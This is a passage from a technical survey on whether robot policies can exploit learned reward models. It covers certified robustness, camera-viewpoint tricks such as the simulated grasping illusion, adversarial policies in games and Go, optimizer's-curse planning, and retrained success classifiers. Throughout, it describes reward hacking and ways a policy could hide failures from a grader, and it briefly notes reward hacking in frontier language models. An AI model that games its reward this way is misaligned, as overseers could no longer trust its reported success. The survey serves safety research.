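Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius the formula can give without further assumptions about f. For any change bigger than R, some classifier has the same probabilities but gives a different label after the change. A particular reward model may well withstand larger changes, but this method cannot prove it.

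Certifying even modest radii lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct labels for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. Ordinary accuracy was 67% with the noise level that worked best at 0.5 and 44% with the one that worked best at 3.

A reward model often returns a number instead of a label, but Cohen and colleagues cite a related result that covers this case. If the original scores lie between 0 and 1, the result limits how quickly the smoothed score can change with distance. With noise of 0.5, the score can still rise from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance of 1.28, so moving an object could easily change the score that much.

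The guarantee also means only that a label stays the same, not that it is correct. If a reward model labels noisy copies of a failed attempt successful 99% of the time at a noise level of 0.5, the smoothed model will certify "success" within a radius of 1.16. A wide, consistent error can therefore have a larger certified radius than a correct label that the model gives less consistently under noise.

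### Guarantees for moving cameras and objects

Pixel distance is a poor measure of movement, because a small turn of the camera can change almost every pixel. A more suitable guarantee would be defined by the amount of movement. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extended smoothing to changes such as rotation by randomizing the angle, so that the guarantee covers a range of angles. This is harder than adding pixel noise because each rotation estimates new pixel values from old ones, so rotating an image twice does not give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the combined angle. The method has to allow for these estimation errors.

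Ruan and colleagues applied the same idea to 3D viewpoints. Their method, ViewRS, randomizes the six numbers that describe a camera's pose and uses a neural radiance field to render the object from each pose. The guarantee holds only for small enough changes in viewpoint.

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) did not use random sampling. For flat scenes such as road signs and runways, geometry determines how each pixel changes as the camera moves. So they calculated upper and lower limits for every pixel and used a verification program to check whether any image within those limits could change the network's answer. They explain that a limit on pixel distance works badly here because a limit wide enough to include the images from a moved camera would also include many that no camera position could produce, and the network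 might fail on those.

Even with this more precise description, the researchers could certify few answers from a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible, which nobody had trained specifically for robustness. They could certify its answer for 16% of test images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it turned by up to one degree. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the share fell from 76% for a sideways turn of up to one degree to 25% for up to five degrees and zero for up to ten. A missing certificate does not prove that a harmful camera movement exists, because the calculated limits can include impossible images and the verification program sometimes runs out of time.

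Standard tests of such methods use far smaller movements. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes an indoor robotics test with camera movements such as 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still describes the movements in this test as tiny. A robot arm, by comparison, may move an object tens of centimetres in a single attempt.

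## How seeing the scene and controlling the view lower the need for robustness

A sticker on a stop sign has the same pattern in sun and rain and from every lane, and its designer has to choose that pattern before knowing which conditions will occur. A robot chooses its movements during the attempt, so it can see where the object lies, pick a movement that suits the scene, and correct it if it goes wrong. It can therefore earn a high average score with several tricks that each work only under some conditions.

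### The advantage of looking first

Write R(a, t) for the score r(t(s(a))) that action sequence a earns under conditions t. Then

E[ max over a of R(a, t) ] ≥ max over a of E[ R(a, t) ], with t drawn from T.

The left side is the average score of a policy that knows the conditions before it acts and always picks the best action for them. The right side is the best average score that any single choice can achieve, and a fixed object can do no better. For any fixed action b, the best action under each condition scores at least as much as b, so the policy's average is at least as high as b's. This holds for every b, including the one with the best average, which proves the inequality. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best under practically all conditions.

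Suppose a reward camera is equally likely to be on the left or right of a table, and a robot has two ways to hide a failure, each of which works for only one camera position.

| Choice | Score, camera on the left | Score, camera on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hide the failure from the left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always hide the failure from the right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Look for the camera, then choose | 1 | 1 | 1 |

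A fixed object gets an average reward of at most 0.5, while a policy that sees the camera before acting gets 1. If there were ten equally likely views and ten tricks that each worked from only one, different view, the fixed object would average 0.1 and the policy would still get 1.

A real robot usually has only partial information about t. If o is what it observes before acting, the best it can do is

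E[ max over a of E[ R(a, t) | o ] ],

which lies between the two sides of the inequality. In the example, a robot that identifies the camera's side correctly 80% of the time earns 0.8.

The inequality applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find. To earn the full score, the training algorithm has to discover both tricks and learn when to use each, which is harder than discovering one. Seeing the scene also helps a robot do the task as intended. For example, *UniviewVLA* (2026) reports that a third physical camera raised a real robot's success rate to 40% at putting a biscuit on a hidden plate and to 53.3% at moving a partly hidden doll, with 15 trials per task. Better observation therefore raises the highest achievable rate of both real and false successes. The comparison with stickers changes because a trick that works under only half of all conditions makes a poor sticker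 but may be a useful part of a policy.

### The noise that remains

Feedback also lets a robot correct its own imprecise movements. In the earlier example, a gripper on a line aimed at the narrow false peak but stopped inside it only 8% of the time. A robot that can see that it missed can aim again. If each try has an independent 8% chance, the robot has about an 81% chance of reaching the peak at least once in 20 tries. This requires sensors fine enough to recognize the right spot and a reward that earlier misses don't affect, for instance because the reward model scores only the final position.

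A robot cannot use feedback to correct for changes that happen after its last action. A block may roll after the gripper releases it, a cloud may darken the room, and the camera adds new noise to the final image. A trick has to work despite these changes, just as a sticker does.

The policy also cannot adapt to anything it does not observe. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the policy received images from two cameras, while the reward model scored images from a third. If someone nudged such a third camera between attempts, the policy's own images might not show the change, so a trick would have to work from both the old and new positions. But if the camera stayed in its new position, later scores would reflect that position, and training could adapt to it without the policy seeing the camera.

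### Fixed cameras and cameras that move with the robot

Feedback matters less if the conditions hardly vary. The stop-sign stickers and the printed turtle had to work from many distances or angles, but a reward camera often stays in one place. Luo and colleagues' reward model, for example, scored eight frames from a third-person camera, taken at the same moments in each attempt. In a simulator, the camera and lighting can be exactly the same every time. The transformation distribution T then shrinks almost to a single condition, and even a trick that works from only one angle can keep earning a high score.

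A single camera is poor at judging depth because each point in its image records a direction but not a distance. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyviewMeter* that a cube resting on another cube can look much like a cube standing behind it. A gripper in front of an object can also look as though it is holding the object.

Simple geometry gives the range of camera positions from which such a trick works. Suppose an object is at distance d from the camera and a gripper is directly in front of it at distance g. If the camera moves sideways by b, the gripper appears to shift across the object by

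b (d − g) / g,

measured at the object's distance. With the object at 1 metre and the gripper at 80 centimetres, the shift is a quarter of the camera's movement. Nudging the camera by 10 centimetres moves the gripper's outline by only 2.5 centimetres, so a wide gripper may still cover the gap. Moving the camera by half a metre shifts the outline by 12.5 centimetres, which would probably expose it.

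A robot can also change the view by pushing an object into the foreground or putting its arm in front of the lens. Blocking the lens increases the robot's reward only if the reward model scores the blocked image higher than a clear image of the failure.

If the reward camera is on the robot's wrist, every arm movement changes the viewpoint as well. The conditions then come from a distribution T(a) that depends on the action, and the policy maximizes

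E[ R(a, t) ], with a drawn from π and t from T(a).

The wrist camera in the mustard-bottle experiment had a similar effect, but the attacker influenced the view only indirectly, through a texture that steered the gripper. A robot that trains on the score from its own wrist camera can learn directly which angles raise that score.

Researchers have already trained robots to choose their viewpoints. In *Reinforcement Learning of Active Vision for Manipulating Objects under Occlusions* (2018), agents that controlled their camera did about as well as agents with a static one in uncluttered scenes, and better when there were distracting objects. Some also received an extra reward of 0.25 for each step on which an object detector found the target, to encourage them to keep it in view. If the reward came from a network that misjudged certain views, the same kind of training could encourage the robot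 to seek out those views. A wrist camera's close view of the fingers can expose a fake grasp, but the robot can also point the camera away from a spill.

### The grasping illusion

In the best-known case of a robot exploiting a viewpoint, from 2017, a simulated robot held its hand between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team had trained it on human preferences, like the backflipping robot. The system kept sending people the pairs of clips for which its prediction of the better one was least certain, but this did not prevent the illusion.

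The fake grasp fooled the human judges whose choices trained the reward model. A network that predicted those choices perfectly would still have scored it too highly, so the error did not depend on any quirk of the network. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped, because the judges would have kept preferring the fake grasp.

The thick white lines that OpenAI added as a depth cue made a hand in front of an object look less like a hand around it. OpenAI said this solved "this particular problem" but gave no figures for how often the illusion occurred before or after the change.

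*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, attributes the illusion to the judges' single perspective. A fixed camera makes the illusion easier to learn, since the hand only has to reach the line between the camera and the object. If the object starts in a different place each time, a policy that observes it can move the hand to the right line on every attempt. The illusion therefore does not need to withstand a change in the object's position or a large change in the camera's.

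### Extra reward cameras

With a second camera at a different angle, the gripper would have to lie on two lines of sight to appear to be at the object in both views, and those lines meet only at the object. A small gripper could do this only by moving very close to the object, though a large arm might still block both views. Engineers have long used several cameras for related reasons. In OpenAI's *Learning dexterity*, a robot hand relied on three cameras to estimate an object's position and orientation, because any one view could be ambiguous or blocked. But those cameras supplied information for controlling the hand, and giving the policy an extra camera doesn't stop the policy from fooling the reward model.

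The protection also depends on how the reward combines the views. In the two-camera example, either trick scores 1 from one side and 0 from the other. If the reward averages the two scores, the trick gets 0.5, so hiding a failure from one camera still scores higher than failing in view of both. If the reward takes the lower score, the trick gets 0, but so does a real success that one camera cannot see.

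Another option is to film every attempt from both sides and pick one recording at random after the robot has stopped. The choice then comes too late for the robot to act on it, so looking first no longer helps and either trick again averages 0.5. The expected reward is the same as with averaging, but individual rewards are noisier and only one recording has to be scored. These figures follow from the example's assumptions, and a real network's scores would be less clear-cut.

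Experiments on recorded attempts show that extra views can make a reward model more accurate. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested their model on 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. The model judged 83.9% correctly with one view and 92.8% with several, so its mistakes fell from 29 to 13. The researchers attribute the extra mistakes with one view to occlusion, as when a hand covers a block during stacking. But only failures scored as successes would reward a robot for failing, and the accuracy figures do not separate these from successes scored as failures.

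Tu and colleagues compared ways of combining two cameras. They started from Robometer, a general reward model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained on more than a million robot and human recordings (*ROBOMETER*, 2026). They adapted it separately to each of four simulated tasks and measured its average error in judging progress, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives results for cameras far to the side of the scene. In the two-camera columns, a second camera always filmed from a standard position.

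| Task | One camera | Two cameras, scores averaged | Two cameras, images processed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Pushing a cube | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Stacking cubes | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.031 |

Averaging helped on two tasks and slightly hurt on the others. One reason may be that the score from a camera with a blocked view still makes up half of the average, even when it is little better than a guess. The model in the last column receives both images before it gives a score, so it can use one image to interpret the other. It also receives each camera's position and angle, but most of the improvement does not depend on this information. For picking up a cube, a joint model without it had an error of 0.037.

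The gain was smaller with real cameras. On three tasks with a real robot arm, the error was 0.104 with the fixed camera alone, 0.107 with the wrist camera alone, 0.103 when the two cameras' scores were averaged, and 0.081 when the model processed both views together. The recordings of the real arm contained no failed attempts, and the simulated error figures left out unlabelled failures. Tu and colleagues therefore say their results do not establish that the model reliably detects failures. They also did not train a policy on the model's scores.

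Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026), in *RMTL*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a cube. The reward was the average score from six fixed cameras, which they used because the gripper could hide the cube from any one of them. A vision-language model scored each image against a short description of the current stage, such as pinching the cube between two fingers. The final system succeeded in about 98% of attempts, judged from the positions of the objects in the simulator. At most about 2% of attempts could therefore have received false high scores, but this does not show that the extra cameras prevented them. Ateş and colleagues compared six cameras with one only in versions that used a single description for the whole task, and both of those versions failed to learn it.

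None of these studies measures whether a policy exploits several reward cameras less than it exploits one. Luo and colleagues did measure exploitation, using the simulator's record of what the robot had done, but their reward model scored a single view. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, describes the broader question of how far a policy can exploit a learned judge as "largely undeveloped" in robotics. It suggests rescoring a trained policy's attempts with judges not used in training and counting how many apparent successes those judges reject. To test cameras in the same way, researchers could train identical policies with one reward camera and with several, then check each policy's high-scoring attempts from angles not used in training. In a simulator, they could also compare the scores with the objects' true positions.

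More cameras would help mainly with errors caused by what a single view hides. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no direct access to contact forces or grasp stability, so it may miss a failure until the effects become visible. A loose grip, for example, can look firm from every side. Extra views may also do little for a model that correctly detects what is in the scene but misinterprets the instruction, such as which drawer the robot should open.

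## Whether trial and error finds inputs that fool a network through actions alone

A robot that can see the scene and change the view has more ways to fool a network, but it still has to find them during training. Most of the physical attacks described so far relied on the gradients of the target network or a similar one. Liu and colleagues, for example, optimized a patch against a substitute policy called Fast-WAM before trying it on others. A robot in ordinary reinforcement learning gets only scores. Experiments in simulated games show that scores can be enough to find an attack, at least when the target network is itself a policy.

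### Searching with gradients and with scores

Let x be the image t(s(a)) that reaches the reward model. An attacker who knew everything about the network, the camera and the physics could calculate how a small change in the robot's actions would change the score:

∂r/∂a = (∂r/∂x) (∂x/∂s) (∂s/∂a)

The first factor is the network's own gradient, the second describes the camera and the third the physics. An attacker who prints textures usually has the first and a workable substitute for the rest. A robot normally has none of them. Its training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights using a different expression,

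∇E[ r ] = E[ r · ∇log π(a) ],

where both gradients are with respect to the policy's weights, and π(a) is the probability that the policy carries out the action sequence a. The algorithm can calculate ∇log π(a) from the policy alone, so it needs nothing from the reward model except the number r. It estimates the average from a batch of attempts, and the update makes movements that scored well more likely.

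Trial and error takes many attempts to find a movement that fools the network. If such a movement occurs once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 100 has only about a 1% chance of including it, and a batch without it gives the algorithm no sign that the movement exists. The search is easier if similar movements earn some reward, because the policy can then approach the misleading one in steps.

Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, measured how much an adversary gains from seeing inside its target. They trained adversaries to beat 20 fixed opponents at a simulated football game. Some adversaries saw only the state of the game, while others also saw numbers from inside the opponent's network, such as the activations of its final layer. Adversaries that saw the activations did as well after 5 million steps as those that saw only the game state did after 50 million,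 and they performed better at the end of training. Both kinds learned by trial and error, since no gradient could pass from the goals back to their actions, so the tenfold reduction in training came from the extra information alone.

### Adversarial policies in simulated games

In 2019, Gleave and colleagues tested whether an adversary could make a policy fail just by moving its own body. They used two-player games between simulated humanoid robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout, and in Sumo Humans two wrestlers each try to stay standing until the other has fallen.

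Researchers at OpenAI had trained the victim policies by self-play, in which each policy practises against old versions of its opponent. That training took between 680 million and 1,360 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the victims and trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% of that number, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary had no access to the victim's weights or activations. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

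In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so the adversary's particular movements mattered, not just their unfamiliarity.

To check that the adversary won by influencing what the runner observed, the researchers replaced the runner's reading of its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value.

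| Runner | Games won by a normal blocker | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Observes its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Receives a fixed reading instead | 78% | at most 1% |

When the runner could not observe its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but almost never lost to the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning because of how its body affected the runner's observations, and had hardly obstructed the runner physically.

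The adversary could also have earned reward by learning to block normally, much as a robot can raise its score either by doing the task or by fooling the reward model. Fooling its opponent won more games than normal blocking did, and the adversary learned to do it in a small fraction of the time the original players had needed to learn the game. Trial and error can therefore find a way to fool a network even when doing the task would also earn reward, particularly if the task takes long practice to learn.

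Tighter limits on the adversary's movements made the attack less reliable. A sumo wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the adversary in that game learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents won.

Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim becomes easier to attack as the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. In the humanoid version of sumo, 24 numbers gave the positions of the opponent's joints. In a version with four-legged "ants" there were 15, and the adversary won much less often. This fits the hypothesis, but an ant's four legs probably also make it harder to topple than a humanoid, whatever it observes.

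A later experiment shows that an adversary can succeed while controlling far fewer numbers. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) trained simulated robots to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walked on the other side of a road. Neither could cross the road, and the human's position was irrelevant to the task. The robot observed about a dozen numbers, including the exact positions of everything in the scene, and the human controlled little more than its own two coordinates.

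Lim and Soh first trained five robots alongside a human that took random steps, and all five earned close to the maximum reward of 6. They then trained adversarial humans to reduce the robots' reward. Average reward fell by as much as 126%, which is possible because a robot loses 0.005 per step and can finish below zero. In a typical failure, the human loitered near a corner of the map and the robot froze on its way to the second box. Adversaries trained against one robot often worked on another, and in at least one case did more damage than the adversary trained against that robot.

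These robots had a clear view, so even perfect perception does not protect a policy that reacts badly to what it perceives. The networks had never learned to ignore the human, and their first layers still gave weight to its coordinates at the end of training. A reward model's score could similarly depend on an irrelevant detail, such as where the arm rests after an attempt.

However, a reward model is probably harder to fool than these victims. Gleave and colleagues' victims had to keep their bodies upright, so one bad movement could make them fall, while a reward model doesn't have to balance. The adversaries also benefited from any failure, as in an untargeted attack, whereas a false high score requires an error in one direction. And the adversaries changed exact position readings, which contain no glare, shadow or camera noise. The games show that trial and error can find harmful inputs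 within a body's limits, but they provide little evidence about whether similar tricks would work through a real camera.

### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary that beat it. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner in You Shall Not Pass, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to handle a normal blocker. A runner trained against both kept most of its skill, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

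The researchers then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first one had, but they did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, takes this as a sign that the retrained runners were meaningfully more robust, an improvement that the win rate alone would not reveal. Retraining had apparently closed off the easiest way to confuse the runner, so the new adversaries had to interfere physically.

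Retraining worked less well in the board game Go, where an adversary can influence its opponent only by placing stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes adversaries that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a program that plays better than any person. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the method and win with it unaided, so it does not depend on one exact sequence of moves. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including repeated rounds of retraining. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one, which suggests that the defended programs had learned to handle particular versions of the attack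 without correcting the underlying weakness.

Lim and Soh had more success with a defence that used no adversary. They trained new robots alongside a human that walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning. This human covered much more of the map than the first one, whose random steps kept it in a smaller area. Against all 15 adversaries, the new robots' average reward stayed between 5.27 and 5.60, about the same as with a harmless human.

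This result is encouraging, but it may be easier to achieve in a small environment. If each coordinate is divided into ten ranges, a walker with two coordinates has to visit 100 combinations to cover the map, while the 24 joint positions in the sumo game have 10²⁴ combinations. Lim and Soh doubt that training can cover the possible observations as thoroughly in more complex settings. They do not say whether they trained new adversaries against the new robots. The adversaries in the final test have the same labels as the original ones. If they are the same adversaries, the test corresponds only to the first stage of Gleave and colleagues' experiment, before new adversaries found another way to win.

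After engineers correct a robot's reward model, training the robot's policy further on the corrected model is equivalent to testing that model against a new adversary. Testing it on recordings of the behavior that fooled it before would not show whether the robot can find a new way to fool it.

### Camera images and physical robots

Camera-based experiments have relaxed some of these restrictions, though usually one at a time. In *Towards Distraction-Robust Active Visual Tracking* (2021), a tracker with a camera learns to keep a moving target in view. The target and several distractors learn movements that block the tracker's view or confuse it visually, so that the target can escape. This is close to Gleave and colleagues' setup, but with images instead of position readings.

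Other researchers search for scene arrangements that make a robot policy fail. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-free search like ViewFool's search for misleading viewpoints. Over 50 rounds of ten simulated settings each, it shifted a probability distribution towards the most harmful settings. They searched separately over the rotation of important objects, the position and strength of a light, and the placement of an ordinary picture on the tabletop. The results table shows failure rates for π0.5, the vision-language-action model that Tex3D also attacked. In unaltered scenes, π0.5 failed in 4% of attempts.

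| What the search could change | Failure rate with random settings | Failure rate after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of objects | 35% | 86% |
| Placement of a picture | 12% | 46% |
| Lighting | 5% | 12% |

The difference between the columns is the effect of the search. For object rotation on one group of tasks, the optimized distribution caused failure in 98% of attempts, but when the researchers made it ten times wider, the rate fell to 18%, the same as for random rotations. The harmful orientations evidently filled a limited region that random sampling mostly missed but the search found within a few hundred trials. Retraining π0.5 on the settings from the search reduced the failure rate for rotation from 86% to 57%, while the failure rate in unaltered scenes rose only from 4% to 5%.

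Some of these failures may have nothing to do with misperception. The search could put an object in any orientation, and a cup lying on its side is harder to grasp even for a robot that sees it correctly. The search also used more information than a single score, because it measured both whether the task failed and how far the policy's actions departed from normal. All three kinds of change caused failures on a real arm, but the search itself had run in simulation.

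*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) also uses no gradients, but its attacker can still print a pattern, wrap it around a sphere and place the sphere in the robot's workspace. In *EnvTrap* (2026), the attacker may only rearrange objects already in the scene before the robot starts. The study tests whether a policy repeats its usual movement when the new arrangement has made that movement dangerous. A robot arm can change what is on a table in roughly the same way, except that it can keep rearranging objects during the attempt.

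The strongest evidence from physical robots is for a different kind of attack, in which the adversary alters a network's inputs directly. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning in simulation to train an adversary against the walking controller of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The controller was unusually robust and had been used in a competition in underground terrain. The attack also worked on the real robot, which lost its balance even on flat ground when the adversary issued misleading speed commands and falsified the estimate of the robot's orientation, both within realistic limits. But a robot facing a reward camera cannot alter the reward network's inputs directly.

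The adversary also had guidance that Gleave and colleagues' adversaries lacked. Besides a penalty for every moment the robot stayed up, it received small rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it or straining its motors, so it could improve before it had caused a fall. Many reward models give partial scores for progress, which could gradually lead a policy to a false high score in the same way.

Sometimes a policy already makes the error before trial and error begins. In the drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues started with a policy that opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts, so trial and error only had to make that mistake more frequent. The weak results of random movement in You Shall Not Pass are a poor guide to such cases. A robot that starts from human demonstrations makes plausible mistakes from the beginning, and these are the mistakes most likely to score well.

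### Plans that nobody has tried

An agent that can plan might not need trial and error, because it could predict the score of a movement it had never made. Even a trick like writing a misleading word could then work on the first attempt. Collecting new human labels during training would be a weaker safeguard, because nobody could label the trick before the robot had used it.

This argument assumes that the agent can predict both what its actions will do and how the reward model will score the results. It could calculate the scores if it could read the reward model's weights, but a robot would usually have to infer them from past scores. The agent's predictions also contain errors, and a search through imagined movements favours those whose scores it overestimates. Some of these will score badly when the robot carries them out. The agent therefore has to find an error in the reward model without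 being misled by errors in its own model of the world.

Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, provide some evidence that a search guided by learned predictions can find failures without trying them. They ran robot policies under different conditions, such as table colour and lighting, and trained a network to place similar outcomes close together on an abstract map. A second policy then learned by reinforcement learning to move around this map towards likely failures, without running the robot again. In four simulated tasks, its predictions about 21 conditions not seen in training were between 61% and 80% accurate. On a real arm, it correctly ranked how likely four objects were to cause failure, including a piece of bread not seen in training. The search again targeted a policy, and building the map required labelled successes and failures, so this is far from a robot planning its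 way to a false high score.

The planning argument also assumes that the agent chooses its plans for their scores, and this is the most disputed step. An agent that compares plans and takes the one a grader rates highest will tend to exploit the grader's mistakes, especially when it compares many plans. Suppose it compares n equally good plans, and the grader's rating of each contains an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. The winning plan's rating will be too high by about 1.5 on average if n is 10, 2.5 if n is 100, and 4.9 if n is a million. Statisticians and decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

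But engineers don't have to build agents that work this way. A reward model can shape a policy during training without the trained policy pursuing a high score. A robot might learn to put cups on shelves and, when it plans, look for ways to get a cup onto a shelf. It would have no reason to search for a camera angle that makes an empty shelf look full, even if it were capable of finding one. On this view, the danger comes from building one part of a system to maximize the rating given by another, and engineers should avoid that design because an unlimited search would probably find inputs that fool any grader.

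The objection holds only if training produces an agent that cares about cups, and training with a flawed reward model may not. Training reinforces a misleading movement that scores well even if the policy does not represent the score, as it did with the adversary that lay on the ground in You Shall Not Pass. The objection is therefore much stronger against the argument about planning than against the argument about trial and error. It also does not apply to a robot that simulates thousands of movements, rates each with a reward model and carries out the highest-rated one, because such a robot is designed to search for high scores.

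Pan et al. (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents typically earned more of a flawed reward and less of the true one, and that their behaviour sometimes changed abruptly at a certain level of capability. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both saw reward hacking in recent training runs of language models. Both findings suggest that greater ability makes exploitation worse, but the rate of exploitation does not show whether training reinforced a particular trick or the agent worked out what the grader responds to.

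A more direct test would be to find an error in the reward model, keep every example of it out of the robot's training attempts, and then let the trained robot plan in a scene where it could either exploit the error or do the real task. If the robot exploited the error on its first attempt, that would be evidence that it was choosing plans by their predicted scores. If it did the task, researchers would also have to check that it could have predicted the false score, for instance by using its planner to score both outcomes. Otherwise, the robot might have done the task only because it failed to predict that the error would score higher.

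## Robots trained on learned success classifiers

One of the simplest learned rewards comes from a classifier that labels a camera image as a success or a failure. A person supplies pictures of the finished task, such as a mug on a coaster, and the robot practises with the classifier's output as its reward. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that robots trained this way usually failed to learn the task. They developed two remedies that correct the classifier during training, using images from the robot's own attempts.

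### From pictures of success to a reward

Let p(s) be the probability of success that the classifier gives for an image s. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, set the reward to

r(s) = log p(s).

A probability of 0.99 gives a reward of −0.01, 0.5 gives −0.69, and 0.01 gives −4.6. The reward often rises gradually as the robot approaches the goal, which helps it learn.

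The classifier also needs pictures of failures. If these come from random arm movements, nearly all of them might show the mug off the coaster and the arm near its starting point. A network could then separate them from the successes by the arm's position alone, and training would not penalize it. A policy could earn a high reward by moving its empty gripper to where the gripper rested in the success pictures. The training data would contain nothing like the resulting image, which has the arm in the finishing position and the mug in the wrong place. Singh and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of failures prevents this only if it covers every state the robot could reach.

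In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) tested a plain classifier in simulation, trained on equal numbers of success states and states from a random policy. In one task, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. The trained ant ended an average of 2.71 metres from the goal when the objective was to be there at every step, and 3.93 metres away, further than where it started, when the objective was to reach it at least once. Singh and colleagues found that policies trained on a plain classifier failed on a real robot arm in all ten trials of each of three tasks.

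Neither comparison shows the classifier's scores alongside the true outcomes, so how much they differ is unknown. Both groups attribute the failures to robots exploiting the classifier, but a robot can also fail because its reward gives it too little guidance.

### Exploitation and ordinary error

Suppose a policy succeeds with probability q. The classifier accepts a real success with probability α and a failure with probability β. The policy's average reward, counting one point for each accepted attempt, is

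αq + β(1 − q) = β + (α − β)q.

As long as α is greater than β, the policy can always raise its reward by succeeding more often. If α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, going from no successes to all successes raises the reward by 0.6, compared with 1 with a perfect classifier. The robot needs more attempts to learn from this smaller difference.

The calculation assumes that the classifier accepts every kind of failure equally often. If it accepts one kind more often than it accepts real successes, the policy gets the most reward by failing in that way. Training then makes that failure more common, which raises β, the average acceptance rate over all the policy's failures. Ordinary errors slow learning but do not grow with training in this way. A count of false successes taken at one point in training cannot show which kind of error is present.

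The plain classifier's results fit either explanation. In simulated tests of opening a door and picking up a ball, Singh and colleagues also trained robots on the true success signal, which gave a reward only at the goal. These robots also failed in most runs, although their reward contained no errors to exploit. In Fu and colleagues' simulation of an arm pushing a cylinder, all five runs with the plain classifier ended at almost the same distance from the goal, as they would if the arm had hardly moved the cylinder. The results after the researchers corrected the classifier are stronger evidence of exploitation.

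### Treating the policy's own attempts as failures

Fu and colleagues' remedy, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier as the policy changes. The user first supplies examples of success. The robot then runs its policy and records the states it visits. The algorithm trains the classifier to separate the user's examples from these states, updates the policy using the new classifier, and repeats the cycle.

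All the recorded states count as failures, even when the robot has in fact succeeded. This works because real successes also appear among the user's examples. Given equal numbers of examples and recorded states, an ideal classifier would give a state s the probability

D(s) = e(s) / [e(s) + v(s)],

where e(s) is how common the state is among the examples and v(s) is how common it is among the policy's states. Suppose the policy spends a tenth of its time in a misleading pose that never appears in the examples. The pose then gets a probability of zero. If a real success makes up a tenth of both sets, it gets one half. The policy therefore loses its reward for the misleading pose soon after it begins to use it.

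The full method also considers which action a the policy took. Its classifier has the form

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / [p(s, a) + π(a | s)],

where p is the learned estimate of success and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p(s, a) − log π(a | s). The second term encourages the policy to keep varying its actions. Because the classifier's formula already accounts for how often the policy takes each action, p can remain high for real successes even when the policy reaches them often.

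The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, with the reward counted at every step.

| Simulated task | Plain classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Crawling to a point | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing a cylinder | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

On the two harder tasks, VICE did better than training on the true signal. The true signal gave no reward until the robot reached the goal, while the learned reward also distinguished between better and worse failures. Part of VICE's advantage over the plain classifier may therefore come from better guidance, not only from removing false successes.

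If the objective is to succeed at least once, a single misleading state can earn the reward, as it can when an attempt is accepted because any one frame looks successful. The ant trained on the plain classifier did worse under this objective, which is consistent with exploiting such states, but its results varied too much between runs to tell whether it did. VICE performed about equally well under both objectives.

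VICE needed 1,000 success images for the maze and 10,000 for the cylinder. It also learns only from the current policy's attempts, which Singh and colleagues say can require millions of steps. A more basic limit is that retraining the classifier cannot help when a failure and a success produce the same image.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring images

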